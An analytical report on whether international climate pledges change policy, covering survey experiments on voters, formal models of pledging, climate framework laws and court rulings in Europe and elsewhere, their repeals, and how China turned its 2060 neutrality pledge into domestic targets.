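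The pledge raised the share of respondents who preferred the 25 percent cut to doing nothing from 64 to 78 percent. It had a larger effect on the choice between the two cuts, raising support for the bigger one from 36 to 65 percent. Support rose among Democrats, independents and Republicans. Tingley and Tomz concluded that even a voluntary commitment can strongly affect public opinion. Telling people that the agreement had no penalties did not change their answers.

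The second experiment varied the price of the 25 percent cut. Tingley and Tomz concluded that pledges are most likely to change the majority view on policies of intermediate cost. At $16 a month, 53 percent preferred the bigger cut to the smaller one even without a pledge. At $128, only 45 percent preferred it even with a pledge. In between, the pledge created a majority, raising support from 36 to 65 percent at $32 and from 27 to 63 percent at $64. This pattern appears only in the choice between the two cuts. When the alternative was to do nothing, the 25 percent cut had majority support at every price even without a pledge, and the pledge added 14 or 15 points each time.

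In the third experiment, Tingley and Tomz varied the size of the pledge and concluded that a government can promise too much or too little. Combined with the first experiment, it gave these levels of support:

| Pledge | 25% cut over doing nothing | 25% cut over 10% cut | 10% cut over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 74% |
| 10% | 76% | 28% | 84% |
| 25% | 78% | 65% | 75% |
| 30% | 69% | 57% | 71% |

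A pledge seems to work as a reference point. It raises support for a policy that meets it over one that doesn't, and it helps less when both fall short. Tingley and Tomz describe a 30 percent pledge as backfiring. Under that pledge, 57 percent supported a 25 percent cut over a 10 percent cut. This was lower than under a pledge of exactly 25 percent, but higher than the 36 percent with no pledge. Support for the 10 percent cut over doing nothing was slightly lower than with no pledge, at 71 rather than 74 percent.

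The 10 percent pledge raises more doubt about whether shallow pledges help. It made people more willing to act at all, but it reduced support for the bigger cut over the smaller one from 36 to 28 percent, below the level with no pledge. Campaigners could use an easy pledge to stop a government from doing nothing, but a government could use the same pledge to resist demands for a bigger cut. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the country is deciding whether to act at all or how much to cut.

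The design may overstate the effect of a pledge in ordinary politics. Respondents in the pledge group read beside each policy whether it would "honor" or "violate" the pledge. Most voters would learn this only if campaigners or journalists told them. The comparison group read that the government had openly refused to join, which may have lowered support in a way that simply making no promise might not.

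### From opinions to votes

Even accurate measures of opinion don't show that governments lose votes for breaking pledges, because people can disapprove of a broken pledge and still vote on other issues. In the draft paper *Do Pledges Bind*, Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) set out to measure that loss. They argue that a target gives voters a simple test, since a government is either on track or not. In about 95,000 short clips of television news on climate change, those that mentioned Paris were ten percentage points more likely to include words from a list that contained "fail", "meet", "pledge" and "target". This is weak support for their argument, because anyone describing the agreement would need words like "pledge" and "target".

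In one experiment, 1,232 people read about a president who had inherited a pledge to cut emissions by 65 percent. Average approval was about 0.45 points lower on a 0-to-1 scale when the president's policies prevented the country from meeting the pledge. The penalty was a little larger when other big emitters were keeping their promises. But abandoning the pledge also meant having a weaker climate policy, so respondents may have disliked the policy rather than the broken promise.

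Casler and colleagues ran another experiment, with about 2,000 people, to separate the two. Everyone read that the president had supported renewable energy and electric vehicles after the country made a pledge. Half also read that, according to independent monitors, these policies made the country much more likely to meet its goal. Approval was 0.546 without this sentence and 0.037 higher with it. The difference is statistically significant but only about a twelfth of the gap in the earlier experiment. It may also overstate the value of keeping a promise, because the extra sentence suggests that the policies work. The designs and samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the earlier gap came from the policy itself.

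The draft answers the objection about votes with an experiment in which 2,013 people chose between pairs of imaginary presidential candidates who differed on twelve characteristics. Candidates who said they would miss the Paris pledge to keep energy cheap won 47 percent of the choices, and those who promised to meet it won 53 percent. The gap was 13 points among Democrats, while Republicans slightly favoured candidates who would miss the pledge. In contests between the two parties, Democrats chose their own party's candidate 67 percent of the time, and 60 percent of the time when that candidate rejected the pledge. The threat of losing votes is therefore most credible in Democratic primaries, where voters can punish a candidate without helping the other party. The votes were hypothetical, however, and the survey drew every respondent's attention to the pledge. Casler and colleagues expect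 similar results in other developed democracies, but leave open whether leaders in autocracies would lose support in the same way.

### When politicians choose pledges with voters in mind

The experiments take the pledge as given, but a leader who expects voters to draw conclusions from a pledge will write it with that in mind. *Pledge-and-Review, Domestic Politics, and Global Public Goods Provision* (Melnick 2025) models this choice. Some leaders are "honest" and want the same climate effort as the typical voter, while others are "captured" by an industry and find effort more burdensome. A leader makes a pledge, which an international organization publishes imperfectly. The leader then chooses how much effort to make and faces an election. Voters want to keep honest leaders and replace captured ones, but they don't know which kind they have and observe the effort only imprecisely.

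Without any pledge, voters re-elect the leader if the effort they observe, x, is at least halfway between what they expect from an honest leader (a₁) and from a captured one (a₀). Both kinds of leader therefore work harder before the election than they would like to, in order to look honest. With a pledge, voters re-elect the leader if

x ≥ (a₁ + a₀)/2 + ln(q₀/q₁) / (τ(a₁ − a₀))

Here q₁ is the probability of the published report if the leader is honest, q₀ is its probability if the leader is captured, and τ measures how clearly voters see effort. A captured leader loses nothing by making the same ambitious pledge as an honest one, so in equilibrium both kinds pledge ambitiously equally often. This makes q₀ equal to q₁ and the logarithm zero. Voters learn nothing from the pledge, and each kind of leader makes exactly the effort it would have made without it. If honest leaders were more likely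 to make ambitious pledges, q₁ would exceed q₀ when such a pledge was reported, the logarithm would be negative, and voters would accept less effort.

Melnick's result depends on the assumption that breaking a pledge does not in itself hurt a leader. In the model, voters use the pledge only to guess what kind of leader they have, whereas in the mobilization argument they object to the broken promise itself. The model also has no campaigners. It gives a good reason to doubt that ambitious pledges reveal sincere governments, but it does not show whether people can hold an insincere government to its pledge.

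Melnick and Smith (2024), in *Shaming Paris*, do include a cost for missing a pledge. A Green party and a Brown party compete for office, and whichever wins pays a penalty σ if it falls short. In the model the penalty comes from other countries, but one imposed by domestic groups would affect the party's choice of effort in the same way. If everyone can see whether the pledge has been met, a party for which effort has cost c will keep any pledge up to

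(1 + √(2cσ)) / c

A Brown party with c = 2 would choose an effort of 0.5 if left alone, and with no penalty it keeps no pledge above that. With a penalty of 0.01 it will keep a pledge of 0.6, and with a penalty of 0.25 it will keep a pledge of 1. The first small penalty has a large effect because the party loses very little by going slightly beyond its preferred policy. So even the small loss of approval in the last Casler experiment could have some effect, provided the pledge goes only a little beyond what the government wanted to do.

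A larger penalty can also encourage insincere pledges. If it cares most about winning office, the Brown party may gain by making a pledge so ambitious that only the Green party would carry it out. Voters who want moderate effort then choose the Brown party, which will accept the penalty and ignore the pledge, because electing the Green party would be expensive. Melnick and Smith compare this with Britain, where Boris Johnson's Conservative government pledged in 2020 to cut emissions to 68 percent below 1990 levels by 2030. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, a later Conservative prime minister, delayed the ban on selling new petrol cars and the phase-out of gas boilers, and tried to present Labour as the more expensive choice. Labour won the 2024 election, which was decided mostly on other issues.

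## Climate pledges written into national law

When Rishi Sunak delayed the ban on new petrol cars in 2023, he left the Climate Change Act unchanged. This 2008 statute commits Britain to a long-term emissions target, now net zero by 2050. A prime minister can drop a policy in a speech but needs a vote in Parliament to drop a statutory target. Until Parliament agrees, campaigners can take the government to court for ignoring the target. People who want governments to keep their climate pledges therefore often try to get them written into national law.

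National laws can require governments to meet their NDC targets, a duty that negotiators deliberately left out of the Paris Agreement. According to *Making and breaking promises* (Baker and Roser, 2024), governments decided in Warsaw in 2013 to call the pledges "contributions" rather than "commitments" so that they would not sound legally binding. Ideally, a government submits an NDC that goes beyond its current policies, adopts measures to close the gap, and can then promise more.

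Baker and Roser describe several ways pledges can fail. Some governments miscalculate what they can do, and some try to look good abroad by pledging more than they intend to deliver. Others intend to keep their pledges but lose an election or a fight with an industry. A statute helps most in this last case, because it makes it harder for the next government to change course.

### What a climate framework law contains

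A climate framework law is a national statute that sets long-term emission targets and creates the bodies and procedures to meet them. It also sets the direction for the rest of national climate policy, as Averchenkova and Chan explain in *Climate Change Laws of the World*. The environmental law charity ClientEarth recommends in *Navigating Net-Zero* (2021) that such laws put clear duties on the government to meet long-term and interim targets, make those duties enforceable, and create an independent adviser. The British and German laws have most of these features.

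| | UK Climate Change Act 2008 | German Federal Climate Change Act 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term target | 80% below 1990 by 2050, raised to 100% in 2019 | Climate neutrality by 2050, brought forward to 2045 in 2021 |
| Interim limits | Five-year carbon budgets, fixed about twelve years ahead | 55% below 1990 by 2030, raised to 65% in 2021, with yearly limits for each sector |
| Independent advisers | Climate Change Committee | Council of Experts on Climate Change |
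| Reporting | The committee reports to Parliament every year and ministers must reply | The government reports to parliament every year |
| Access to courts | Campaigners can ask judges to review ministers' decisions | The act gives individuals no new rights, but environmental associations can sue |

In Britain, the Climate Change Committee recommends a cap on emissions over a five-year period. Ministers propose a cap, Parliament votes on it, and ministers must then publish policies to meet it. Each cap is set about twelve years before its period begins, so the ministers who set it are rarely the ones who have to meet it. Later ministers who want a looser cap must ask for the committee's advice and go back to Parliament.

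Germany originally made individual ministries responsible for emissions in their sectors. If transport emissions exceeded the sector's limit for the year, for example, the transport ministry had three months to present an emergency programme.

Such duties can also change how officials divide up money and staff. *Impacts of climate framework laws* (Averchenkova, Higham and colleagues, 2024) draws on 73 interviews with people involved in climate policy in Germany, Ireland and New Zealand. One New Zealand adviser said that the head of a department with a limited budget starts by asking what the law requires. An Irish local official said that no local authority had anyone working on climate action before the government strengthened Ireland's law in 2021, and that all of them did afterwards. Officials also used the law to support requests for more money. The law's design also mattered. Germany's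 climate council was less effective because it had no clear mandate to recommend policies and the government had no duty to respond to its findings.

### Whether pledges led to the laws

Averchenkova and colleagues count nearly 60 countries with a climate framework law. Côte d'Ivoire and Turkey passed new ones in 2025, according to National Sustainability News' *Global rise in climate laws*. Other counts are much higher because they use broader definitions. In 2015, before the Paris conference, researchers at the London School of Economics (LSE) found frameworks for limiting emissions in 75 countries and the European Union, according to the news site edie. By 2018 they counted 139 countries with framework laws on either emissions or adaptation, according to CleanTechnica's *All Paris Agreement Signees Have At Least One Climate Policy* (2018). Because the later count includes adaptation, the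 difference between the two figures does not measure growth.

Britain passed the best-known framework law seven years before the Paris Agreement, so the agreement can't have caused it. Friends of the Earth had campaigned for the law, and only a handful of members of parliament voted against it. Since then, British pledges have tended to follow the law. For example, the government based its NDC for 2035, a cut of 81 percent, on the Climate Change Committee's advice, and used the pledge mostly to tell other countries about a target already worked out at home.

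Germany's law did come after the Paris Agreement, and its opening section refers to the agreement's temperature goal. But in 2010 the German government had already adopted the target of cutting emissions 55 percent by 2030, so this number too came from domestic policy.

International politics may still have helped Britain to legislate. Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins (2015), in *Do international factors influence the passage of climate change legislation?*, cite earlier research on the 2005 Group of Eight (G8) summit at Gleneagles, which increased public concern about climate change before the 2008 act. To study such influences more widely, they analysed 419 climate laws that 63 countries passed between 1990 and 2012. They tested whether countries passed more laws when other countries had passed more, and whether they did so in the four years after governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol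 or around the time they hosted the annual United Nations climate conference.

Hosting a climate conference was clearly associated with more legislation. Hosts passed about twice as many climate laws as otherwise expected in the year of the conference and the two years after it. Fankhauser and colleagues found no significant increase in the two years before a conference, which is some evidence against the possibility that governments volunteer to host because they already have laws on the way. Few countries have hosted a conference, so hosting explains only a small share of the world's climate laws.

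They also found a strong effect of other countries' laws, and concluded that climate legislation spreads from country to country. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The estimate uses the number of laws in all other countries, which is the world total minus the country's own. According to the article, the model also includes a separate effect for each year, which absorbs the world total because that total is the same for every country in a given year. This leaves only the country's own total, with a minus sign. The result may therefore mean only that countries with few laws pass more new ones than countries that already have many.

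Other evidence suggests that countries copy one another's climate laws. Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden have adopted legislation similar to Britain's since 2008, according to *The United Kingdom Climate Change Act*, a case study from PATPA, a partnership on climate transparency.

The estimate for Kyoto has a similar problem. Taken literally, it implies that law-making across all countries fell by more than 99 percent after 1997, when it actually rose. It is more informative to compare the simple average number of laws per country per year for countries on the treaty list with binding Kyoto targets and for the rest.

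| Period | Countries with Kyoto targets | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1993 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1994–1997 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1998–2001 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 2002–2005 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 2006–2009 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 2010–2012 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

Countries with and without targets were level before Kyoto. Those with targets then moved ahead, and the gap was statistically significant between 2002 and 2009. This fits the idea that an international obligation leads to domestic laws, although the countries with targets were also richer on average. The targets were binding and negotiated between governments, so the finding may not apply to NDCs.

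The evidence on voluntary pledges is mostly about timing. Climate Policy's *National Action on Climate Change Now Covers 89% of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2018), a summary of a later study, reports that national climate action spread in step with landmark agreements, and links the growth of national climate laws and strategies especially to the negotiations around the Copenhagen Accord. Law-making peaked between 2009 and 2013, before Paris. According to CleanTechnica, governments introduced 106 laws and policies between the Paris Agreement and the 2018 count, and only 28 of them referred to the agreement. Drafters who cited Paris had the agreement in mind, but they might have written the law without it.

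Domestic politics also affects when climate laws pass. A companion article, *The political economy of passing climate change legislation* (Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins, 2015), found that democracies were less likely to pass climate laws just before an election, and that left-wing and right-wing governments passed similar numbers. A pledge might therefore speed up a law that a government already wanted, but no study here shows that pledges commonly produce laws that governments would otherwise have refused.

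### Whether the laws cut emissions

Even if a pledge does lead to a law, the law still has to change emissions. Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation*, studied 1,092 laws in 133 countries between 1999 and 2016. They included executive orders and major government policies as well as acts of parliament. To limit the influence of a country's size and economic growth, they used carbon dioxide emissions divided by gross domestic product (GDP). They estimated roughly this relationship:

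ln(emissions / GDP) = −0.0078 × recent laws − 0.0179 × older laws + other influences

Recent laws are those passed in the previous three years. The other influences include income, the business cycle, air temperature, the size of the service sector and the rule of law. The model also allows for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affect all countries in the same year, such as cheaper solar panels.

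Emissions per unit of GDP are about 0.78 percent lower for each recent law a country has, and about 1.79 percent lower for each older law. A country with one recent law and five older ones would have emissions about 10 percent higher without them. Across all 133 countries, Eskander and Fankhauser estimated that climate laws reduced carbon dioxide emissions in 2016 by 5.9 billion tonnes, or about 15 percent. The laws offset only about a third of the growth in emissions since 1999.

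Almost all of the reduction came from acts of parliament. Each older act was associated with a reduction of about 2.5 percent, while the estimate for executive orders was close to zero and not statistically significant. This supports the view that passing a statute matters, though the average may not apply well to countries such as China, which makes much of its climate policy through government plans. The effect of an older law was a reduction of about 2.4 percent where the rule of law was strongest and 0.3 percent where it was weakest.

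Eskander and Fankhauser think the time lags and the variety of laws in their data make a spurious correlation unlikely. But the selection problem that von Stein found with IMF members also arises here. A newly elected government that cares about climate change may pass laws, subsidize wind farms and refuse permits for coal plants at the same time, and the model would attribute all of the results to the laws. The model controls for lasting differences between countries but not for changes of political will within them. The database also records only the latest version of a law, so a repealed law can drop out of the count, which may make laws look more effective than they are.

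The study also counts every law equally, whether it is Britain's Climate Change Act or a rule on biofuel in petrol, so its estimates do not isolate the effect of framework laws. Only the last year of the data falls after the Paris conference, so the estimates do not measure the effect of laws that implement NDCs.

In the LSE interviews, which deal specifically with framework laws, Averchenkova and colleagues found the laws' effect on emissions harder to assess than their effect on government. Interviewees credited New Zealand's law with prompting a discount on electric cars, and Ireland's with changes to planning rules that had held up wind farms. They linked Germany's law to a 2023 act to phase out fossil fuel heating, which parliament weakened after strong opposition. Some interviewees also worried that an ambitious target makes politicians complacent, because it gives the impression that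 they are already dealing with the problem.

These accounts come from people who had taken part in climate debates, and the researchers did not compare the three countries with similar ones that had no framework law. The accounts are good evidence that ministries reorganized themselves but much weaker evidence that emissions fell.

### How courts have used targets

According to the Canada Climate Law Initiative (2026), people and organizations had filed more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries by the end of 2025, over three quarters of them since 2015. The United States accounts for 2,078 of the cases. Some of the most important cases concern a government's own climate target.

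In the Netherlands, the environmental foundation Urgenda and about 900 citizens sued the government for planning to cut emissions too slowly. In June 2015, six months before the Paris Agreement, a court in The Hague ordered the government to cut emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019. The Supreme Court relied on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights, and used non-binding material to decide what those rights required. Climate scientists had said that rich countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent, and governments had repeatedly acknowledged this at United Nations conferences. The Dutch government had aimed for 30 percent until 2011, and could not explain to the court why a smaller cut was now enough.

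Dutch emissions in 2020 were just over 25 percent below 1990 levels. The government had closed a coal plant early, but the pandemic also cut travel and industrial production that year. So the Netherlands complied with the court's order, but we can't tell how much of the reduction the order caused.

In the German case, Neubauer, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2021 that the country's 2019 framework climate law was partly unconstitutional because it did not say in enough detail how emissions would fall after 2030. The court reasoned that if Germany used up most of its remaining emissions by then, it would have to make drastic cuts later, at the expense of young people's freedom. It also used the Paris temperature goal, which parliament had written into the law, to interpret the state's constitutional duty to protect the environment. Within months parliament raised the 2030 target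 for emissions cuts from 55 to 65 percent and brought the climate neutrality target forward by five years. A federal election was due that September and climate protests had been large, so the ruling was probably not the only cause. More than half of the German and Irish interviewees in the LSE study named a single successful court case as a key impact of their country's law.

Courts can enforce a planning duty. In 2020 Ireland's Supreme Court struck down the government's climate plan because it was too vague to meet the requirements of the country's 2015 climate act. Parliament strengthened the act the following year. British judges ruled against their government's climate plans in 2022 and 2024 for similar reasons. The Irish and British judges told ministers to write a better plan but left them to choose the policies. In 2024 South Korea's Constitutional Court took an approach closer to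 Neubauer when it ruled that the country's law needed targets for 2031 to 2049.

In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women who argued that heatwaves endangered their health. The court held that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because it had missed its earlier emissions target and had not set a carbon budget or an equivalent limit. The government argued that its NDCs had guided policy in much the same way as a carbon budget, but the judges didn't accept them as a substitute. They expected a date for carbon neutrality, interim targets, evidence of progress and regular updates. A framework law has much the same parts. Both houses of the Swiss parliament then passed declarations objecting to the judgment, and the government said it already met the requirements.

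In an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, requested by the United Nations General Assembly, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) said that governments do not have complete freedom over what they put in their nationally determined contributions (NDCs). Each new NDC must be more demanding than the last, reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and be capable of making an adequate contribution to limiting warming to 1.5°C. How much this requires depends on the country's past emissions, level of development and circumstances. The court also said that governments must do their best to carry out their NDCs through domestic measures, but it did not require them to succeed.

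The legal scholar Petra Minnerop had argued for a stronger duty in *Nationally Determined Contributions Post-Global Stocktake* (2025), which holds that an NDC becomes binding on a government once the government has submitted and registered it. The ICJ opinion is not binding, but national judges can cite it. The International Institute for Sustainable Development lists the opinion, along with those of two other international courts, among the decisions that treat climate action as a legal duty.

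If national judges follow the ICJ, governments will have less freedom to set their own NDCs, and campaigners will be able to challenge weak pledges as well as broken ones. But governments may respond by making vague pledges that are easy to defend in court. Baker and Roser note that some governments already promise little in order to protect themselves from international pressure.

### Governments that weakened their laws

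A law protects a pledge only until parliament changes or repeals that law. Fankhauser and colleagues mention the Canadian and Australian repeals described below, and Carbon News (2026) reports the American one.

| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Canada | Parliament repealed the 2007 act on implementing the Kyoto Protocol |
| 2014 | Australia | Parliament repealed the act that had put a price on carbon |
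| July 2024 | Germany | An amendment ended the duty of individual ministries to make up for missed sector limits |
| November 2024 | Scotland | Parliament abandoned its target of a 75% cut by 2030 and its yearly targets |
| October 2025 | United Kingdom | The Conservative opposition promised to repeal the Climate Change Act |
| December 2025 | New Zealand | Parliament lowered the 2050 target for cutting methane from farming and waste from 24–47% to 14–24% |
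| February 2026 | United States | The Trump administration repealed the basis of federal climate rules for vehicles |

The American rules were regulations, and Congress had never passed a climate framework law, so the administration could act without a vote. California and Connecticut began planning a legal challenge.

Canada and Australia had climate statutes, but new majorities soon repealed them. Opposition parties had passed the Canadian act against the wishes of a minority Conservative government. When Friends of the Earth sued to enforce it, the Federal Court ruled in 2008 that this was a matter for Parliament rather than judges, and the Conservatives repealed the act after they won a majority. The main opposition party in Australia had also opposed the carbon price when it passed, then campaigned against it and won the 2013 election.

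Britain's act had support from all the main parties and has lasted through several changes of government. A law may protect a policy best when the opposition has voted for it, or wide agreement may protect the policy and the law may only be a sign of that agreement. The Conservatives have promised to repeal the act. If they win the next election, due by 2029, whether they do so would help show which explanation is right.

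The LSE interviews offer a rough test, because the researchers asked people whether their country's climate law would prevent backsliding. Averchenkova and colleagues published the answers in March 2024, before most of the recent reversals. Among those with a view, 10 of 13 in Germany, 11 of 12 in New Zealand and 4 of 9 in Ireland thought the law gave some protection to long-term targets. Interviewees were less confident about interim targets and specific policies.

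Germany has dropped a near-term climate duty but so far kept its long-term target. In November 2023 a Berlin court ordered the government to produce emergency programmes for transport and buildings because both sectors had exceeded their emissions limits. The cabinet had already proposed abolishing this duty in June 2023, and the change took effect in July 2024. The target of climate neutrality by 2045 survived, and in March 2025 parliament wrote it into the constitution as one of the purposes of a large investment fund. Scotland likewise gave up its 2030 target and kept its goal of net zero by 2045.

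In New Zealand, where the interviewees were most confident, parliament weakened the long-term methane target within two years, although it kept the goal of net zero for other greenhouse gases. It had passed the original targets almost unanimously in 2019. Parliament has only one chamber, so it moved fast. The government announced the new target in October 2025 and parliament approved it by the end of the year, whereas the German amendment took just over a year.

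A framework law seems to slow the reversal of climate pledges somewhat, mostly by protecting distant targets and by forcing a government to defend the change in public. It gives much less protection to the policies needed in the next few years, which reduce emissions soonest. How long it delays a reversal depends on how quickly a parliament can legislate and how many parties still want the law.

A government can also keep its pledge but remove the legal requirement that domestic policy follow it. New Zealand's climate law required the government to set the limits and price controls in its carbon market in line with its NDC. In November 2025 the government announced that it would remove this requirement but keep the NDC.

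## China's 2060 carbon neutrality pledge

In Britain or Germany, campaigners can sue the government over its climate law, and voters can remove it from office. In China, the Communist Party controls the courts and faces no opposition party that could win an election over a broken climate promise. A pledge may still change policy there, because a promise the country's leader makes abroad is also an order to officials at home.

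After the leader announces a goal, ministries write plans to reach it, and provincial governments write their own. The Party considers the results when it decides whom to promote. State-owned companies and banks shift their spending because they expect the goal to last. This can work even if the leader made the promise for show, but only as long as the leadership still cares about the goal, because nobody outside the leadership can enforce it.

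A leader can also give such an order without telling the United Nations. The pledge's own effect is therefore only what the international announcement adds, such as a deadline, more embarrassment if the government drops the goal, or a signal that reaches officials and investors at once.

### How the leadership decided

On 22 September 2020 Xi Jinping, China's president and Party leader, told the United Nations General Assembly by video that China aimed to peak its carbon dioxide emissions before 2030 and would reach carbon neutrality before 2060. Carbon neutrality means removing as much carbon dioxide from the air as the country emits. Monteith and Wang (2020), of the ClimateWorks Foundation, wrote the following week that the 2060 goal had astonished people but the peak date had surprised nobody. China had already promised in Paris to peak around 2030, and East Asia Forum (2021) called the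 new date only a marginal advance.

According to a 2020 Bloomberg News report, *The secret origins of China's 40-year plan to end carbon emissions*, scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing quietly spent more than a year modelling routes to net zero before the pledge. Xie Zhenhua, who had led China's climate negotiations for over a decade, oversaw the work and sent the proposal to the leadership, probably through Vice Premier Han Zheng. Most of the officials and industry groups involved in earlier climate decisions knew nothing about it. Days before the speech, European leaders pressed Xi for a neutrality goal on a video call, and he gave no hint that he was about to announce one.

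Two activists who had worked with Xie told Bloomberg that the plan met less resistance because it started slowly. It left the hardest changes until after 2035, and they thought an earlier peak date would have provoked a backlash. According to *Shaping China's Climate Community* (2023), Chinese climate scientists have influenced policy only when the leadership actively supported them. Most ministries had not been consulted on the 2060 goal, so it was not a summary of their existing plans. But its supporters designed it to demand little in the first decade.

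### Turning the speech into instructions

In March 2021 the government published its five-year plan for 2021–25. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* notes that it was the first such plan to refer to the long-term climate goals. The plan introduced the idea of a cap on emissions but did not set one. That June the securities regulator told listed companies to add a section on environmental and social responsibility to their annual reports, and encouraged them to describe what they were doing to cut emissions. *Navigating Emission Reduction*, a study of this rule, notes that the regulator issued it to support the peaking and neutrality goals.

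In October 2021 the leadership published the first parts of its "1+N" system. The "1" is a general guideline from the Party and the government, and the "N" is a growing set of plans for sectors such as energy, industry, construction and transport. An action plan for peaking carbon emissions before 2030 required each province to write its own, and most did so in 2022 and early 2023.

The national carbon market opened in July 2021, initially for power plants. It does not cap total emissions, because each plant gets permits in proportion to the electricity it produces. If the standard were 0.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a plant that emitted 0.90 tonnes would have to buy permits for the extra 0.05 tonnes on every megawatt-hour, and a plant that emitted 0.80 tonnes could sell permits for 0.05. The cleaner plant would have more permits to sell if it ran more, so total emissions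 can still rise. The government has since added steel, cement and aluminium.

China's plans for a national carbon market predate the pledge. Local trial markets began in 2013, and Xi promised a national one in 2015 in a joint statement with Barack Obama. The scheme had progressed slowly, but the environment ministry issued its trading rules within four months of the 2020 speech.

### The power cuts of 2021

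Some officials responded too eagerly. In July 2021 the Politburo, the Party's top policy-making body, criticized "campaign-style" carbon reduction, meaning sudden, crude measures to show results. The following month the planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, published a table showing that energy use per unit of GDP had risen in nine provinces. Several local governments then rationed electricity or ordered factories to cut production to meet their energy targets.

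It is hard to say how much of this the pledge caused. Beijing had long set energy targets for provinces, and some cities in Zhejiang had cut power to factories in December 2020 to meet their five-year targets. Coal was also scarce and expensive in 2021, while regulated electricity prices kept power companies from passing on the cost. The coal shortage, more than any climate target, caused the blackouts that hit homes in the northeast in September. Still, some officials were probably making overzealous carbon cuts, since the leadership warned against them.

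The energy targets also penalized the use of renewable power, because a factory running on solar used up its province's energy allowance much as one running on coal did. In December 2021 the leadership decided to stop counting new renewable energy against the limits and to move gradually from controlling energy use to controlling carbon emissions. The plan for 2026–30 removed the binding target for energy use per unit of GDP. Ma Jun, who directs a Beijing environmental institute, told Patel (2026, *Q&A*) that this was a "major policy evolution" because it leaves more room for renewables and restricts fossil fuels more tightly.

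### Grading provincial leaders

The clearest link between China's international pledges and officials' careers came more than five years after the speech. In April 2026 the General Offices of the CCP Central Committee and State Council published the *Comprehensive Evaluation and Assessment Measures for Carbon Peaking and Carbon Neutrality*. Under these rules, Beijing will grade every province's Party committee and government on the peaking and neutrality goals, and explicitly on China's NDC targets. The Party's personnel department supervises the grading. According to China Policy's *Carbon control indicators to evaluate Party officials*, the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership group, reviewed the rules, which is extremely rare for climate policy.

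Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, published the planning agency's explanation, in which an official described the goals as a "solemn commitment" to the international community. Five control indicators cover total emissions, emissions per unit of GDP, coal use, oil use and the share of energy from non-fossil sources. Nine supporting indicators cover areas such as transport and industry. Beijing Review (2026) describes the grades:

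- **Excellent:** the province meets all fourteen indicators.
- **Unqualified:** it misses at least one control indicator or at least three supporting ones.
- **Qualified:** any other result.

The Party will use the grades when it appoints and supervises provincial leaders. Researchers at MERICS, a German institute that studies China, expect those leaders to keep putting the economy first unless they see leaders of other provinces punished. The first grades will cover 2026, so nobody can test that prediction yet.

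### How demanding the targets were

In December 2020 Xi announced further targets for 2030, which China included in its updated NDC in 2021. We can compare them with what was happening before the pledge.

| Target for 2030 | Pace before the pledge | Pace the target required |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 gigawatts (GW) of wind and solar capacity | about 63 GW added a year, 2017–19 | about 67 GW a year |
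| Emissions per unit of GDP more than 65% below 2005 | fell about 4.3% a year, 2005–20 | a fall of about 3.9% a year |
| 25% of energy from non-fossil sources | share rose about 0.8 points a year, 2015–20 | about 0.9 points a year |

All three targets required roughly the existing pace. China reached 1,200 GW in 2024, six years early. The required pace was hardly faster than the average before the pledge. This is better evidence that the target was shallow than the early finish, because a pledge that set off a building boom would also be met early.

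The target for carbon intensity, or emissions per unit of GDP, also looked easy. By 2020 China had already cut carbon intensity by 48 percent from its 2005 level, and MERICS concluded that it could probably reach the 2030 target of 65 percent without much extra effort. But economic growth became more energy-intensive during the pandemic. The government aimed for a further cut of 18 percent in 2021–25. The official annual figures added up to only 12.4 percent, according to *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, a commentary by Myllyvirta and Schäpe for the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air. That would put carbon intensity in 2025 about 54 percent below its 2005 level, and reaching 65 percent by 2030 would take a further cut of about 23 percent from the 2025 level.

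The government set a target of 17 percent instead. It also announced that the cut for 2021–25 had been 17.7 percent, after adding emissions from industrial processes such as cement-making to the calculation. Cement output had been falling with the property market, so including these emissions made the record look better, but Myllyvirta and Schäpe say this can't explain the whole revision. They conclude that the leadership met its target by changing the data. If the 2020 figure stays the same, the new figures would put carbon intensity at about 35.5 in 2030, very close to the pledge. When the target proved harder to meet than it had looked, the pressure on officials led at least partly to a change in how they measured the result.

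The latest plan also sets no cap on total emissions. Myllyvirta and Schäpe calculate that its target allows emissions to grow by 3 to 6 percent by 2030, whereas the old method would have required a cut of 2 percent. Larsen, writing for the London School of Economics, argues that the weaker targets are sensible foresight and don't mean China has given up on a green transition.

In September 2025 Xi announced China's NDC targets for 2035. China promised for the first time to reduce its total greenhouse gas emissions, by 7 to 10 percent from their peak. According to USC Dornsife's *Trump's words aren't stopping China, Brazil and many other countries* (2025), campaigners and other governments had hoped for more. The promised cut constrains China if its emissions would otherwise stay level, but only weakly if they were going to fall anyway. China also promised about 3,600 GW of wind and solar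 capacity by 2035. It had 1,800 GW at the end of 2025, so it needs to add about 180 GW a year, roughly half of what it added in 2024.

### Emissions since the pledge

China's emissions rose sharply in the months after the speech, as construction and heavy industry recovered from the pandemic, and did not level off until 2024. Myllyvirta (2026) estimated in *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months* that they fell by 0.3 percent in 2025. His later estimates for 2026 are in *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* and *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid*.

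| Quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| First | +2% | Grid operators left more wind and solar power unused |
| Second | −1% | Oil use fell 9% after the war on Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz |
| Third | −3.1% | Oil use fell again, and clean power grew by more than twice as much as electricity demand |

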